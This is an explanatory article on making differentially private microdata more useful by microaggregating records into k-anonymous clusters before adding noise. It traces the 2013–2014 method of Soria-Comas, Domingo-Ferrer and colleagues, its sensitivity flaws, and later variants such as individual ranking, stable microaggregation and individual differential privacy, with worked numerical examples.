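# Josep Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues on making differentially private data more useful with microaggregation and k-anonymity

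## k-anonymity, differential privacy and the cost of noise in published records

In 2013 Jordi Soria-Comas, Josep Domingo-Ferrer, David Sánchez and Sergio Martínez proposed a way to publish records about individuals under differential privacy, a strict mathematical guarantee that normally requires a lot of random noise. Their method averages similar records in groups of at least k, then adds the noise. One person's data have less influence on an average over k people than on that person's own record, so less noise is needed to hide that influence.

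The four worked at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia. Domingo-Ferrer leads the university's security and privacy group, and RENIC's *CRISES* (2025), a profile of the group by a Spanish cybersecurity research network, lists Sánchez and Martínez as members. Domingo-Ferrer's background is in statistical disclosure control, a field that developed in official statistics and studies how to publish useful data without exposing the people in them. ICREA's *Josep Domingo Ferrer*, a profile by a Catalan research institution, names the field as one of the professor's main interests, and Academia Europaea's *Joseph Domingo-Ferrer* lists a research contract from the US Census Bureau for 2000–2001.

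Statisticians in this field traditionally mask a data set, measure how much risk and usefulness remain, and adjust the masking until both are acceptable. In the late 1990s computer scientists began to use privacy models, which are conditions, fixed in advance, that the published data must satisfy. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025) explain in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* that these models are attractive because a guarantee by design should spare the publisher the measuring. k-anonymity and differential privacy were the first models in the two main families. Microaggregation, or averaging in groups, is an older statistical practice. Domingo-Ferrer and Sramka, in *Disclosure Control by Computer Scientists*, place k-anonymity on the computer-science side and microaggregation on the statistical side, so the 2013 proposal draws on both traditions.

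The four first presented the method at TrustCom in Melbourne in July 2013, in a conference paper titled *Improving the Utility of Differentially Private Data Releases via k-Anonymity*. Soria-Comas's doctoral thesis, which Domingo-Ferrer supervised, included a chapter on the method that same year. The full journal article followed in 2014 in *The VLDB Journal*, volume 23, pages 771 to 794.

### What a published record can give away

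The method is meant for microdata, which are data sets with one record per person or company rather than totals or averages. Analysts like microdata because they can run any analysis on them, including ones nobody had thought of when the data were published, but an intruder can do the same.

Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez distinguish three kinds of disclosure. In identity disclosure, an intruder works out whom a published record describes. In attribute disclosure, the intruder learns, exactly or nearly, a confidential value such as someone's income or diagnosis. In membership disclosure, the intruder learns that a person's data were in the data set. They consider attribute disclosure the most serious, and hold that the other two do harm only when they lead to it. For example, finding out that someone is in a file of patients who all have the same disease reveals the disease, whereas finding them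 in a national census reveals nothing because everyone is in it.

Deleting names and identity numbers does not prevent any of this. Attributes such as age, sex and postcode, called quasi-identifiers, each identify few people alone, but a combination of them may fit only one person. An intruder can often look up the combination in an electoral roll or may already know it. According to a much-cited estimate by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, a five-digit postcode, a date of birth and a sex are enough to single out 87% of the United States population.

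### k-anonymity, by coarser values or by averages

k-anonymity requires every combination of quasi-identifier values in a release to be shared by at least k records. An intruder who knows the quasi-identifiers of a target then faces at least k candidates, and has a chance of at most 1/k of picking the right one.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish six records with k = 3. The records below are invented. Age and postcode are the quasi-identifiers, and the diagnosis is confidential.

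| Original age and postcode | After generalization | After microaggregation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 43001 | 20–39, 430xx | 31, 43001 | diabetes |
| 31, 43001 | 20–39, 430xx | 31, 43001 | diabetes |
| 34, 43004 | 20–39, 430xx | 31, 43001 | diabetes |
| 52, 43201 | 40–59, 432xx | 56, 43201 | asthma |
| 57, 43201 | 40–59, 432xx | 56, 43201 | hypertension |
| 59, 43205 | 40–59, 432xx | 56, 43201 | depression |

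Generalization was the original way to achieve k-anonymity. It makes values coarser until enough records match, usually with some suppression, which means deleting records too unusual to fit in any group. The generalized values are still true but less precise. Domingo-Ferrer and Vicenç Torra proposed microaggregation as an alternative in 2005, mainly because generalization turns numbers into intervals and so loses their numerical meaning. In the table, the average age of the six patients is 43.5 both before and after microaggregation, but an exact average can't be computed from the intervals. Postcodes have no meaningful average, so the most common postcode in each group replaces the others.

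*Utility-Preserving Differentially Private Data Releases Via Individual Ranking Microaggregation* (Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2015) describes microaggregation in two steps. The publisher first divides the records into clusters of at least k, with the records in each cluster as similar as possible, and then replaces each record with its cluster's centroid, usually the average. The difficult step is finding the best clusters. This can be done quickly for one attribute, but for several the problem is NP-hard, which means that no efficient exact method is known, so practitioners use heuristics.

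The standard heuristic is MDAV, short for "maximum distance to average vector". It computes the average of all records, finds the record farthest from that average, and groups this record with its k − 1 nearest neighbours. It then finds the record farthest from that record, builds a second cluster around it in the same way, sets both clusters aside and repeats the procedure on the remaining records. Working inwards from the extremes keeps the clusters compact, but it also makes each cluster depend on every record in the file, which is harmless for k-anonymity but a serious problem for differential privacy.

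The first three rows of the table show the best-known weakness of k-anonymity. A neighbour who knows that a 34-year-old from postcode 43004 attended the clinic cannot tell which of the three records belongs to that patient, but still learns that the patient has diabetes, because all three do. This is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure, and stricter models such as t-closeness address it by putting conditions on the confidential values in each group.

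An intruder's prior knowledge can also weaken the protection. A colleague who has heard that the 52-year-old has asthma can rule out that record, leaving the other two patients in a group of two instead of three. The publisher can guard against this by treating every attribute, including the diagnosis, as a quasi-identifier. Every attribute must then be masked, so the data lose more detail, though Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez point out that differential privacy also masks every attribute when applied to whole records.

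### Differential privacy

Differential privacy makes no guess about what an intruder knows. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, the updated version of the 2006 paper that introduced the idea, place the condition on the procedure that produces the output, whatever the output happens to look like. A randomized procedure κ satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two data sets X₁ and X₂ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

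Pr(κ(X₁) ∈ S) ≤ exp(ε) × Pr(κ(X₂) ∈ S).

Since X₁ and X₂ are interchangeable, the two probabilities are always within a factor exp(ε) of each other. The parameter ε is called the privacy budget. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so each output is almost equally likely whatever any one person's record contains. The factor rises to about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, where the guarantee provides little protection.

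The Tarragona group usually takes "differ in one record" to mean that one record's values change, whereas Dwork and colleagues, in the updated paper, take it to mean that a record is added or removed. The choice matters little here, because a procedure with budget ε under the second definition has a budget of at most 2ε under the first.

Differential privacy only limits how much one person's participation in a study reveals, so anyone can still learn facts about the population. Dwork and colleagues give the example of Alice, whom an intruder knows to be a smoker. A differentially private study finds that smoking and lung disease are correlated, and the intruder concludes that Alice is at high risk. Dwork and colleagues don't consider this a failure of differential privacy, because the intruder would have reached the same conclusion if Alice had stayed out of the study.

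The usual way to satisfy the condition for a numerical answer is to add random noise. The amount depends on the sensitivity Δ, the largest change in the answer that changing one record can cause. When the answer consists of several numbers, the change is the sum of their absolute changes. The noise comes from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its scale is Δ/ε, which is also the average absolute value of the noise.

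This works because the density of a Laplace distribution with scale λ differs by a factor of at most exp(d/λ) between two points a distance d apart. Changing one record moves the true answer by at most Δ. With λ = Δ/ε, the density of any published value therefore changes by a factor of at most exp(Δ/λ) = exp(ε), as the definition requires.

Sensitivity depends on the values an attribute could take, not on the values in the file. If incomes can run up to 100,000 but the highest in the data is 62,000, the publisher must still calibrate the noise to 100,000, because the guarantee covers every possible pair of neighbouring data sets. Sánchez and colleagues say this is why differentially private outputs can be so badly distorted.

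In differential privacy, the budgets of several releases about the same people add up, which is called sequential composition. If two hospitals with overlapping patients each publish results with budget ε, a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε. Under parallel composition, releases computed from separate groups of people, each with budget ε, have an overall budget of ε because no one's data go into more than one release. Differential privacy is also immune to post-processing, so rounding the output or discarding impossible values uses none of the budget as long as nobody looks at the original data again.

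### The same noise on an average and on a single income

Suppose the publisher wants to release the average income of 1,000 people with incomes between 0 and 100,000, and sets ε = 1. Changing one person's income moves the average by at most 100,000/1,000 = 100, so Δ = 100 and the noise has scale 100. For an average of 30,000, that is an error of about a third of a percent, which most users would not notice.

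If the publisher releases the income in one person's record, changing that income can move the answer by 100,000, the whole range, so the noise also has scale 100,000. A true income of 30,000 comes out negative about 37% of the time, and the noise exceeds 50,000 in either direction about 61% of the time. The publisher can use post-processing to move impossible values back into the range, but this does not recover the lost information.

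Publishing a column of incomes amounts to answering this question once for every person. Parallel composition keeps the whole column at ε = 1, since each answer concerns a different individual, but every entry still carries noise of scale 100,000. Averaging the noisy column cancels some of that noise, but the error still has a standard deviation of about 4,500, against about 140 when the average is released directly. For a subgroup of ten people, the standard deviation is about 45,000. The crudest statistics therefore survive with reduced accuracy, but the finer comparisons for which people want microdata do not.

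Publishing more attributes means adding more noise to each, because the attributes of one record belong to the same person and their privacy budgets add up. If ε = 1 is split evenly among ten attributes, income gets a budget of 0.1 and noise of scale 1,000,000.

Most earlier work on differentially private data sets publishes noisy counts rather than noisy records, as Sánchez and colleagues recount. The publisher divides the range of each attribute into intervals, counts the people in each combination of intervals, or cell, and adds noise to the counts. Changing one record moves one person from one cell to another, which alters the counts by 2 in total, so at ε = 1 the noise has scale 2. This is small if the cells hold hundreds of people, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of attributes. Ten intervals on each of six attributes give a million cells, and with 1,000 people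 at least 999,000 of them are empty. Noise of scale 2 is large relative to counts of 0 and 1. Wider intervals put more people in each cell but make the data less precise. Some methods avoid part of the problem by counting only a few attributes at a time and reconstructing the full data set from those counts, which works well when most attributes are only weakly related.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, whatever noise is used, a single differentially private release of d-bit records cannot answer every low-sensitivity question with useful accuracy unless the number of records grows exponentially with d. A one-off release has to sacrifice accuracy on some analyses to be useful for others. Any method that makes differentially private records more accurate must therefore give something up, and averaging loses the differences between people in the same group.

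The noise has scale Δ/ε, so a publisher can reduce it only by raising ε or lowering Δ. Reducing the noise on a single income to a scale of 1,000 would take ε = 100, and a factor of exp(100) gives no meaningful privacy protection. Soria-Comas and colleagues instead set out to lower Δ, the influence of one record on what the publisher releases, by averaging the records first.

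## Averaging records before adding noise: the method of 2013 and 2014

The publisher first microaggregates the records and then adds Laplace noise to the centroids. The clustering uses every attribute, including the confidential ones, because differential privacy covers the whole record. Soria Comas (2013), in *Improving data utility in differential privacy and k-anonymity*, the doctoral thesis that accompanied the proposal, treats publishing a data set as answering a query for each person's record. The method instead answers a query for the average record in that person's cluster. This helps if the average stays close to the record and depends much less on any one person.

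If one of the k records in a cluster changes by Δ, the largest possible change in a record summed over its attributes, the cluster's average moves by only Δ/k. This assumes that the other k − 1 records stay in the cluster, which ordinary MDAV does not guarantee.

### Why ordinary MDAV fails

Changing one record moves the overall average from which MDAV starts, which can make a different record the farthest from it. The first cluster then forms around that record, and all the later clusters are formed from a different set of remaining records.

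Soria Comas illustrates this with 15 records, two attributes and k = 5. After one record changes, two of the three clusters differ from their closest counterparts by more than one record, and their centroids move sharply. In the worst case, a centroid can move as far as an individual record can. Iftikhar, Wang and Lin (2019), in *Publishing Differentially Private Datasets via Stable Microaggregation*, point out that all n/k centroids might move by Δ, for a total of (n/k)Δ. Averaging with ordinary MDAV can therefore make a release more sensitive than the original records.

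Soria Comas's remedy is insensitive microaggregation, which requires that when one record changes, the old clusters can be paired with the new ones so that the two clusters in each pair differ by at most one record.

### Sorting by a rule that ignores the data

If the records are sorted by a rule that doesn't depend on the data and then divided into groups of k, changing one record can move it from near the front of the order to near the back. Every record in between then moves up one place. Each group in that stretch loses one record and gains one, and the other groups stay the same.

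Unlike the values of a single attribute, records with several attributes have no natural order. There is no obvious reason to put a 30-year-old who earns 50,000 before or after a 50-year-old who earns 30,000. Soria Comas creates an order by choosing a reference point at a corner of the domain, for example an imaginary record with the lowest possible value of every attribute, and sorting the records by their distance from it. If two records are equally far away, the one with the lower first attribute goes first. If their first attributes are also equal, the second attribute decides, and so on. The distance formula divides each attribute by its possible range rather than by its variance in the file, as standard formulas do, because the variance changes when a record does.

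MDAV becomes insensitive when it uses a distance that agrees with such an order. Soria Comas also proves a more general result. An algorithm that repeatedly removes the k lowest-ranked records, until fewer than 2k remain for the last cluster, is insensitive if and only if the publisher fixes the sequence of orders in advance and no order contains ties. If the data could influence an order, someone could construct two files that differ in one record but have clusters that differ in several. Ties cause the same problem, because the algorithm might pick one of two tied records in the first file and the other in the second. Conversely, if the orders are fixed, removing the first cluster from two files that differ in one record leaves remainders that also differ in at most one record. The same argument applies to each later cluster.

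The orders can differ, so the publisher can use the corners of the domain in turn. Two attributes give four corners, and four attributes give 16. Starting at one corner and then moving to the opposite one imitates how MDAV works inwards from the extremes.

Insensitive MDAV produces less homogeneous clusters than ordinary MDAV. Records at the same distance from a corner lie along an arc, and the two ends of an arc can be far apart, so an old person with a low income may share a cluster with a young person with a high one. Using several corners reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. On 1,080 census records with k = 30, Soria Comas found that ordinary MDAV altered the variance of federal income tax by about 6%, and the insensitive version by about 13%. Iftikhar and colleagues also found that ordinary MDAV lost less information, on the same file and on a larger one.

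Categories such as occupations and countries cannot be averaged or given Laplace noise, so the method relies on a taxonomy, a tree of concepts in which asthma falls under respiratory disease, which falls under disease. Two categories are farther apart when they have a smaller share of their ancestors in common, counting the categories themselves as ancestors. In a simple tree, asthma is at distance 0.58 from bronchitis and 0.85 from diabetes, which shares only the top concept with it. The category with the largest total distance to all the others serves as one edge of the domain, and the category farthest from it serves as the opposite edge. The centroid of a cluster is the concept with the smallest total distance to the cluster's values. To protect it, the publisher draws the centroid at random using the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy that makes a concept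 exponentially less likely to be drawn as its total distance grows. Any concept in the taxonomy can be drawn, even one that does not occur in the cluster. Larger clusters tend to produce larger gaps between the totals, so the concept with the smallest total is drawn more often.

### How much noise the centroids need

Soria Comas adds noise of scale Δ/(kε) to the centroids. Adding the same noise to the original records would guarantee only kε-differential privacy. At k = 30, the noise is a thirtieth of what it would be without averaging. In the thesis, Soria Comas justifies this scale by parallel composition, arguing that each answer concerns a different record.

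Parallel composition requires that one person's data affect only one of the answers. No record belongs to two clusters at once, but changing a record can alter the membership of many clusters, as the line of people shows. All n/k centroids may move, each by up to Δ/k. The sensitivity of the whole release is therefore

(n/k) × (Δ/k) = nΔ/k².

An example with six records comes close to this limit. Each record has two attributes, which can each range from 0 to 10.5, so Δ = 21. The publisher sets k = 2 and sorts the records by distance from (0, 0). The first record then changes from (10, 0) to (0, 10.5), which moves it from first to last in the order.

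| Cluster | Records before | Centroid before | Records after | Centroid after | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (10, 0), (7.1, 7.1) | (8.55, 3.55) | (7.1, 7.1), (0, 10.1) | (3.55, 8.6) | 10.05 |
| Second | (0, 10.1), (7.2, 7.2) | (3.6, 8.65) | (7.2, 7.2), (10.2, 0) | (8.7, 3.6) | 10.15 |
| Third | (10.2, 0), (7.3, 7.3) | (8.75, 3.65) | (7.3, 7.3), (0, 10.5) | (3.65, 8.9) | 10.35 |

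Each cluster changes by only one record, as insensitivity requires, yet all three centroids move by about 10. The shifts add up to 30.55, close to the limit of 3 × 10.5 = 31.5. The noise in the thesis would be enough for a total shift of only 10.5. Without averaging, the sensitivity would be 21, so in this case averaging increases the noise the publisher needs.

The artificial order causes the problem. The records at (10, 0) and (0, 10.1) are almost the same distance from the corner but lie on opposite sides of the domain, so when records shift one place in the order, a cluster can swap one for the other. With a single attribute, records that are close in the order also have similar values, and the shifts of all the centroids add up to at most Δ/k.

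Averaging reduces the noise only if nΔ/k² is smaller than Δ, so k must exceed √n. For 1,080 records k must be at least 33, for 30,162 records at least 174, and for a million records over 1,000. The gain is small when k is just above √n. Cutting the noise to about a tenth requires k = 100 for 1,080 records, and the published file then contains only ten different records. For a million records, the same reduction requires clusters of more than 3,000 records.

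In their 2015 paper, Sánchez, Soria-Comas and colleagues give the larger sensitivity and the condition k > √n, and attribute both to the method of 2013 and 2014. They consider it highly unlikely that one change would shift every centroid by the full Δ/k, but accept that the noise must allow for it. *Database Anonymization* (2016), by Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Soria-Comas, nevertheless repeats the thesis's argument for noise of scale Δ/(kε) in its chapter on the method. In *Conciliating Privacy and Utility in Data Releases via Individual Differential Privacy*, Soria-Comas, Sánchez and colleagues (2025) still appeal to parallel composition across clusters, but they process one attribute at a time, where the total shift stays within Δ/k anyway.

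Iftikhar and colleagues tested the insensitive version of MDAV using the larger sensitivity. It reduced the noise only when k was at least about 33 for the 1,080 census records and about 64 for a file of 4,092 records about sales to consumers. These thresholds follow from the formula, so the test isn't independent evidence for it, but it does show how the method performs with noise that covers the worst case.

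### What the thesis's noise guarantees

With 1,080 records and k = 30, there are 36 clusters. Noise of scale Δ/(kε) guarantees ε-differential privacy when the total shift is at most Δ/k. But the total shift can be 36 times as large, so the guarantee in the worst case is 36ε. At ε = 1, one person's record could change the probability of an output by a factor of exp(36), or about 4 quadrillion.

This calculation assumes that all copies of a centroid receive the same random noise. The algorithm in the thesis instead draws noise separately for every record, so averaging the 30 noisy copies of a centroid removes much of the noise. Sánchez and colleagues warn in their own version that separate draws multiply the sensitivity by k, which cancels the benefit of averaging the records first. By their reasoning, with k = 30, the guarantee weakens from 36ε to 1,080ε.

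Even with shared draws, a publisher willing to accept a budget of 36ε would do better to add noise directly to the original records. The noise scale would then be Δ/(36ε), smaller than the Δ/(30ε) in the thesis, and the records would keep the detail that averaging removes.

### The thesis experiments

Soria Comas tested the method on two files that researchers in the field often use. The tests on Census, which has 1,080 records, used four amounts of money: federal income tax, the payroll deduction for Social Security, interest income and the income of other persons. The tests on Adult, which has 30,162 records, used two categorical attributes, occupation and native country. ε was 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10, and k ranged from 1, which means no averaging, to 100.

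The thesis measures information loss by the sum of squared differences between the original and masked values. It measures disclosure risk by record linkage, as the share of masked records that are correctly matched when an attacker links each one to the nearest original record. The worst-case guarantee in these experiments is weaker than the nominal ε. For Census at k = 30 it is at least 36 times weaker, and on Adult a single change could affect more than 1,000 clusters.

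The table shows how many times smaller the square root of the squared error was at k = 30 than without averaging.

| Nominal ε | Census | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.20 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 9.92 | 3.34 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 2.70 |

The gain is largest at ε = 1, where the error on Census was only about 1.5 times that of ordinary MDAV at k = 30 with no noise. At ε = 10 there is less noise to remove, so the loss from averaging soon dominates. The error falls sharply up to about k = 5 and rises slowly beyond k = 10.

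At ε = 0.1 and below, Soria-Comas judges the data hardly useful with or without averaging. In the Census data at ε = 0.1 and k = 30, the published average federal income tax was off by 28% and the average interest income by 775%. In the 2025 paper, Soria-Comas and colleagues call 0.01 and 0.1 the safe values of ε, so the method helped least where the group now considers the protection adequate. Results also varied between attributes at ε = 1, where averaging cut the error in the average tax from 69% to 0.3% but left the average interest income off by 62%. A likely reason is that a few very large interest incomes widen the range, which makes the noise far larger than the interest most people receive.

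Averaging also made records easier to link. On Census at ε = 1, correct matches rose from about 0.2% to about 1%, which is roughly eleven times the rate of random guessing. Ordinary MDAV at k = 30 allowed 3.3% correct matches. On Adult the rate reached about 0.05%, or about fifteen times random guessing. These risks are low in practice, but they were measured for one kind of attack on two files. Differential privacy is supposed to hold against any attack on any file, so the low linkage rates cannot make up for the weaker guarantee.

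### Bounds taken from the data

Another flaw in the Census experiments is that they take each attribute's upper bound from the data, which would remain a problem even with enough noise for the worst case. Soria Comas set the lower bound at zero and the upper bound at 1.5 times the largest value in the file, calling this a reasonable estimate if the file represents the population well, including its outliers. Iftikhar and colleagues adopted the same rule.

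However, the largest value comes from one person's record. If the highest interest income in the file is 40,000, the upper bound is 60,000, and anyone who learns the bound can divide it by 1.5 to recover that income exactly. The bound may appear in the published data, because the thesis keeps all noisy values within the range. If it does this by replacing values above the bound with the bound, then the bound is the highest value in the published file and probably appears many times. The bound also sets the scale of the noise and the corners from which the algorithm sorts the records, so changing that one record can change the whole procedure.

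A publisher can avoid this by choosing bounds from public knowledge, such as a legal limit on a payroll deduction. Soria-Comas and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some attributes are difficult to bound. Interest income, for example, has no obvious upper limit, and a bound large enough to be safe raises Δ and increases the noise in proportion.

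## Later versions that need less noise

In *Improving the Utility of Differential Privacy via Univariate Microaggregation* (2014), Sánchez, Domingo-Ferrer and Martínez proposed averaging one attribute at a time, which avoids the artificial order that whole records require. Sánchez and colleagues used the same approach in their 2015 paper.

The technique is individual ranking. The publisher sorts the records by age, replaces each group of k consecutive ages with their average, then does the same for income and each other attribute. A person's age cluster and income cluster may contain different people. The clusters are more homogeneous than clusters of whole records because their members need to be similar in only one attribute. Soria-Comas notes in *Differentially Private Data Sets* (2019) that clustering whole records works poorly with many attributes because the records tend to be far apart.

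With individual ranking, a combination of averages may still belong to only one person, so the result is not k-anonymous. Sánchez and colleagues cite earlier work that found the method's disclosure risk unacceptably high, so the protection has to come from the noise.

### Why the shifts add up to at most Δ/k

Take the values 1 to 6 with k = 2, and change the 1 to a 10.

| Cluster | Values before | Average | Values after | Average | Shift |
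|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Middle | 3, 4 | 3.5 | 4, 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Highest | 5, 6 | 5.5 | 6, 10 | 8 | 2.5 |

All three averages move, but the shifts add up to only 4.5, which is the change of 9 divided by k.

The same happens with any sorted values. Suppose one value rises from x to x′ and moves to a higher cluster. Its old cluster loses x and gains a₁, the smallest value of the next cluster. That cluster loses a₁ and gains a₂, the smallest value of the one after it. This continues up to the cluster that receives x′, which loses its own smallest value, aₚ. The sums of the clusters therefore rise by

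(a₁ − x) + (a₂ − a₁) + … + (x′ − aₚ) = x′ − x.

None of the terms is negative, because the values are sorted, and the values between x and x′ cancel, leaving x′ − x. Since this difference is at most Δ and each average is its cluster's sum divided by k, the averages shift by at most Δ/k in total. The same bound holds if the value falls. If n is not a multiple of k, one cluster has more than k values, and its average shifts even less.

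### One draw per centroid and a share of the budget per attribute

Noise of scale Δ/(kε) is therefore enough for the averages of one attribute, provided that all k copies of an average receive the same random draw. If an average shifts by d, its k copies shift by a total of kd, so separate draws would need k times as much noise. With a shared draw, the extra copies add no information about the average.

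The m attributes share the privacy budget equally, so each gets ε/m and noise of scale mΔ/(kε), where Δ is now the range of that attribute. Without averaging, the scale would be mΔ/ε, so averaging makes the noise k times smaller for any k above 1, however many records the file contains. For example, if a file has ten attributes, incomes range from 0 to 100,000 and ε = 1, clusters of 50 records reduce the noise scale for income from 1,000,000 to 20,000.

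This calculation covers the averages but not the grouping, which the published rows also reveal. Suppose six people have the values 1 to 6 in each of two attributes, with k = 2. The same pairs of people share a cluster in both attributes, so the published file has at most three different rows. If the first person's value in the first attribute changes from 1 to 10, the pairs in that attribute change as in the table above, and the file has six different rows. Anyone can tell the two files apart by counting the different rows, however much noise the publisher adds. Differential privacy rules this out for every ε, because an output that is possible for one file must also be possible for its neighbours.

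Sánchez and colleagues overlook this in their proof, which assumes that the same entries share a centroid in both files. Their guarantee holds for a single column in random order, but not for records with several attributes.

### How much better the results were

Sánchez and colleagues compared the later method's noise scale with that of the earlier method, which they give as nΔ/(k²ε). The two scales are equal when n/k = m. With 1,080 records (n) and 13 attributes (m), the earlier method would add less noise only if k were above 83. With eight attributes, k would have to be above 135.

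This comparison understates the earlier method's noise because it uses the range of one attribute for both methods. Changing a person's record can change all 13 attributes, so the earlier method must also divide its privacy budget among them. Its noise is then n/k times that of individual ranking, so individual ranking needs less noise whenever the file has more than one cluster.

Sánchez and colleagues masked eight attributes of the Census file and measured how much each attribute's variance changed, as a multiple of the original variance. The table gives the results for the first attribute, with individual ranking before the slash and the earlier method after it.

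| ε | k = 2 | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.89 / 25.06 | 21.74 / 24.57 | 20.75 / 23.05 | 15.27 / 17.38 |
| 1 | 22.84 / 25.01 | 8.08 / 20.19 | 2.33 / 9.80 | 0.38 / 0.95 |
| 10 | 9.42 / 24.77 | 0.16 / 3.06 | 0.02 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.89 |

At ε = 1 and k = 50, the error in the variance was 2.33 times the true value, compared with 9.80 times for the earlier method. The later method is clearly better, but still too inaccurate for most analyses. At ε = 0.1, neither method gave a usable variance.

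The earlier method did worse than individual ranking in 83 of the 96 comparisons in Sánchez and colleagues' figures, although they write that it always did worse. Twelve of the 13 exceptions are at ε = 0.1, where individual ranking did slightly worse for all eight attributes at k = 2 and for four of them at k = 25. The other exception is the fourth attribute at ε = 1 and k = 100.

Averaging can also harm the data more than the noise it avoids would have. At ε = 10, protecting several attributes in clusters of more than about 45 records distorted the distributions of their values more than plain Laplace noise did.

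### Treating the averaged file as the data to protect

In *Differentially Private Data Sets Based on Microaggregation and Record Perturbation* (2017), Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer left the 2015 method out of their comparison because they considered its sensitivity calculation flawed and its noise too small. They proposed a different approach, in which the data publisher microaggregates the records with any algorithm, discards the originals and treats the averaged file as the data set to protect. They followed this up in *Knowledge-Based Systems* in 2018.

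The clusters are then fixed. Changing one record in a cluster of k moves only that cluster's centroid, by at most Δ/k, so the publisher can use ordinary MDAV instead of the insensitive version, which is less accurate. Clusters can also differ in size, and larger ones need less noise.

However, the guarantee no longer covers how far the published file depends on a participant's original record, which is what the participant would want to know. If that record were different, the clusters might be different too. With ordinary MDAV on whole records, all n/k centroids could move by Δ, so noise of scale Δ/(kε) guarantees only nε for the original records, or 1,080ε for the Census file. With individual ranking and clusters of equal size, the total shift stays within Δ/k, but the rows still reveal the grouping.

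Soria-Comas and Domingo-Ferrer also showed that, within their approach, individual ranking works better than clustering whole records. If each attribute's share of ε is proportional to its range, every attribute gets the same noise as it would with whole-record clusters, and the averages stay closer to the original values. On four Census attributes, this version at ε = 1 had about the same squared error as the 2014 method at ε = 10.

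### Stable microaggregation

Iftikhar and colleagues, at the Australian National University, tried to keep whole-record clusters while limiting how many clusters a change to one record can affect. They call microaggregation stable if changing one record alters at most two clusters, each by one record. The total shift is then at most 2Δ/k regardless of the number of records, which is smaller than Δ for any k above 2.

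Their algorithm takes two neighbouring files, clusters the first with ordinary MDAV, and copies the clusters to the second, with the changed record replacing the original. If the changed record is now closer to another cluster, the algorithm swaps it with the member of that cluster that gives the smallest information loss, so at most two clusters change.

The algorithm makes the clusters similar only because it takes both files as input. A publisher has only one file, though, and would cluster it with ordinary MDAV. A publisher with the neighbouring file would do the same, and the two sets of clusters could be entirely different. The bound of 2Δ/k therefore does not apply to an actual release, so noise based on it does not guarantee ε-differential privacy.

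Iftikhar and colleagues tested the method on the Census file and the file of 4,092 sales records, with ε from 0.01 to 10 and k from 2 to 100. The method lost less information than insensitive MDAV and plain Laplace noise at every ε. Much of that advantage comes from adding less noise. On the Census file at k = 20, for example, the noise scale is 27 times smaller than with insensitive MDAV.

### Individual differential privacy

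Standard differential privacy requires similar outputs for every possible pair of neighbouring data sets. *Individual Differential Privacy* (2016), by Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Megías, proposed requiring this only for pairs that include the actual data set D. A procedure satisfies this weaker condition if, for every neighbour D′ of D and every set S of outputs, replacing D with D′ changes the probability of an output in S by a factor of at most exp(ε) in either direction.

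Soria-Comas and colleagues, who applied the idea to microdata in 2025, argue that it protects each participant as well as the standard definition does. In their view, participants need their own records hidden in the actual data set, which the publisher knows when choosing the noise. The publisher can then replace the usual sensitivity with the local sensitivity, which is the most the answer can change when one record in that data set changes.

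Local sensitivity makes the amount of noise depend on the data. The proof that it is enough uses the noise level calculated for D for both D and D′. But a publisher who held D′ might use a different level, and an intruder can exploit the difference.

Protivash, Durrell and colleagues (2022) turned this into an attack in *Reconstruction Attacks on Aggressive Relaxations of Differential Privacy*. Their co-author Daniel Kifer had commented on the original proposal. In their example, six people have incomes of 5, 8, 15, 16, 17 and 18. The attacker asks whether more than three people earn at least 1 but less than 10. Only two do, and changing one record cannot bring the count above three. The local sensitivity is therefore zero, and the attacker receives an exact "no", coded as 0.

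The attacker then asks whether more than two people are in that range. One change could now reverse the answer, so the publisher adds noise. With a budget of 10⁻¹⁰ per question, the reply is a number in the billions. The exact first answer shows that the count is at most two, and the noise in the second shows that it is at least two. The attacker can reconstruct the whole file by repeating this with narrower ranges and other attributes, while the stated budget stays as small as desired. Protivash and colleagues show that the attack still works if the noise is never zero.

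Their attack requires asking many questions, so it doesn't apply directly to the 2025 method, which publishes a single file. But the noise in that file also depends on the data.

### Two ways to reduce the noise further

Soria-Comas and colleagues use individual ranking and give two ways to calculate the local sensitivity. Suppose incomes can range from 0 to 100,000 and a cluster contains 30,000, 31,000, 32,000, 33,000 and 35,000. Under standard differential privacy, the sensitivity of the cluster's average is 100,000/5 = 20,000.

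The domain-based version considers the largest change possible from the incomes actually in the cluster. Here that change is from 30,000 to 100,000, which gives 70,000/5 = 14,000. The noise can fall by at most half, because every value is at least half the range away from one end.

The cluster-based version first replaces the lowest value in the cluster with the second lowest, and the highest with the second highest. The cluster becomes 31,000, 31,000, 32,000, 33,000 and 33,000. If the income of 30,000 changes to 100,000, the replacement lowers it to 35,000, which is now the second highest value. An extreme value therefore has little influence, however large it is.

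Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the three lowest values in a cluster, in increasing order, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the three highest, in decreasing order. The sensitivity is the larger of

(b₁ − a₂) + (a₃ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂) and (b₂ − a₁) + (b₂ − b₃) + (a₂ − a₁),

divided by the size of the cluster. In the example it is 7,000/5 = 1,400, a tenth of the domain-based figure. The publisher no longer needs an upper bound for attributes such as interest income to calculate the noise.

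However, both calculations treat each cluster separately. Suppose 1,080 people have incomes of 1, 2, 3, up to 1,080, and k = 5. The cluster-based formula gives each of the 216 centroids a sensitivity of 1. If the lowest income rises from 1 to 1,081, every centroid shifts by exactly 1. Each centroid has noise of scale 1/ε, so the privacy loss adds up to 216ε. At ε = 0.1, the probability of an output can change by a factor of exp(21.6), or about 2.4 billion, which violates even the weaker definition.

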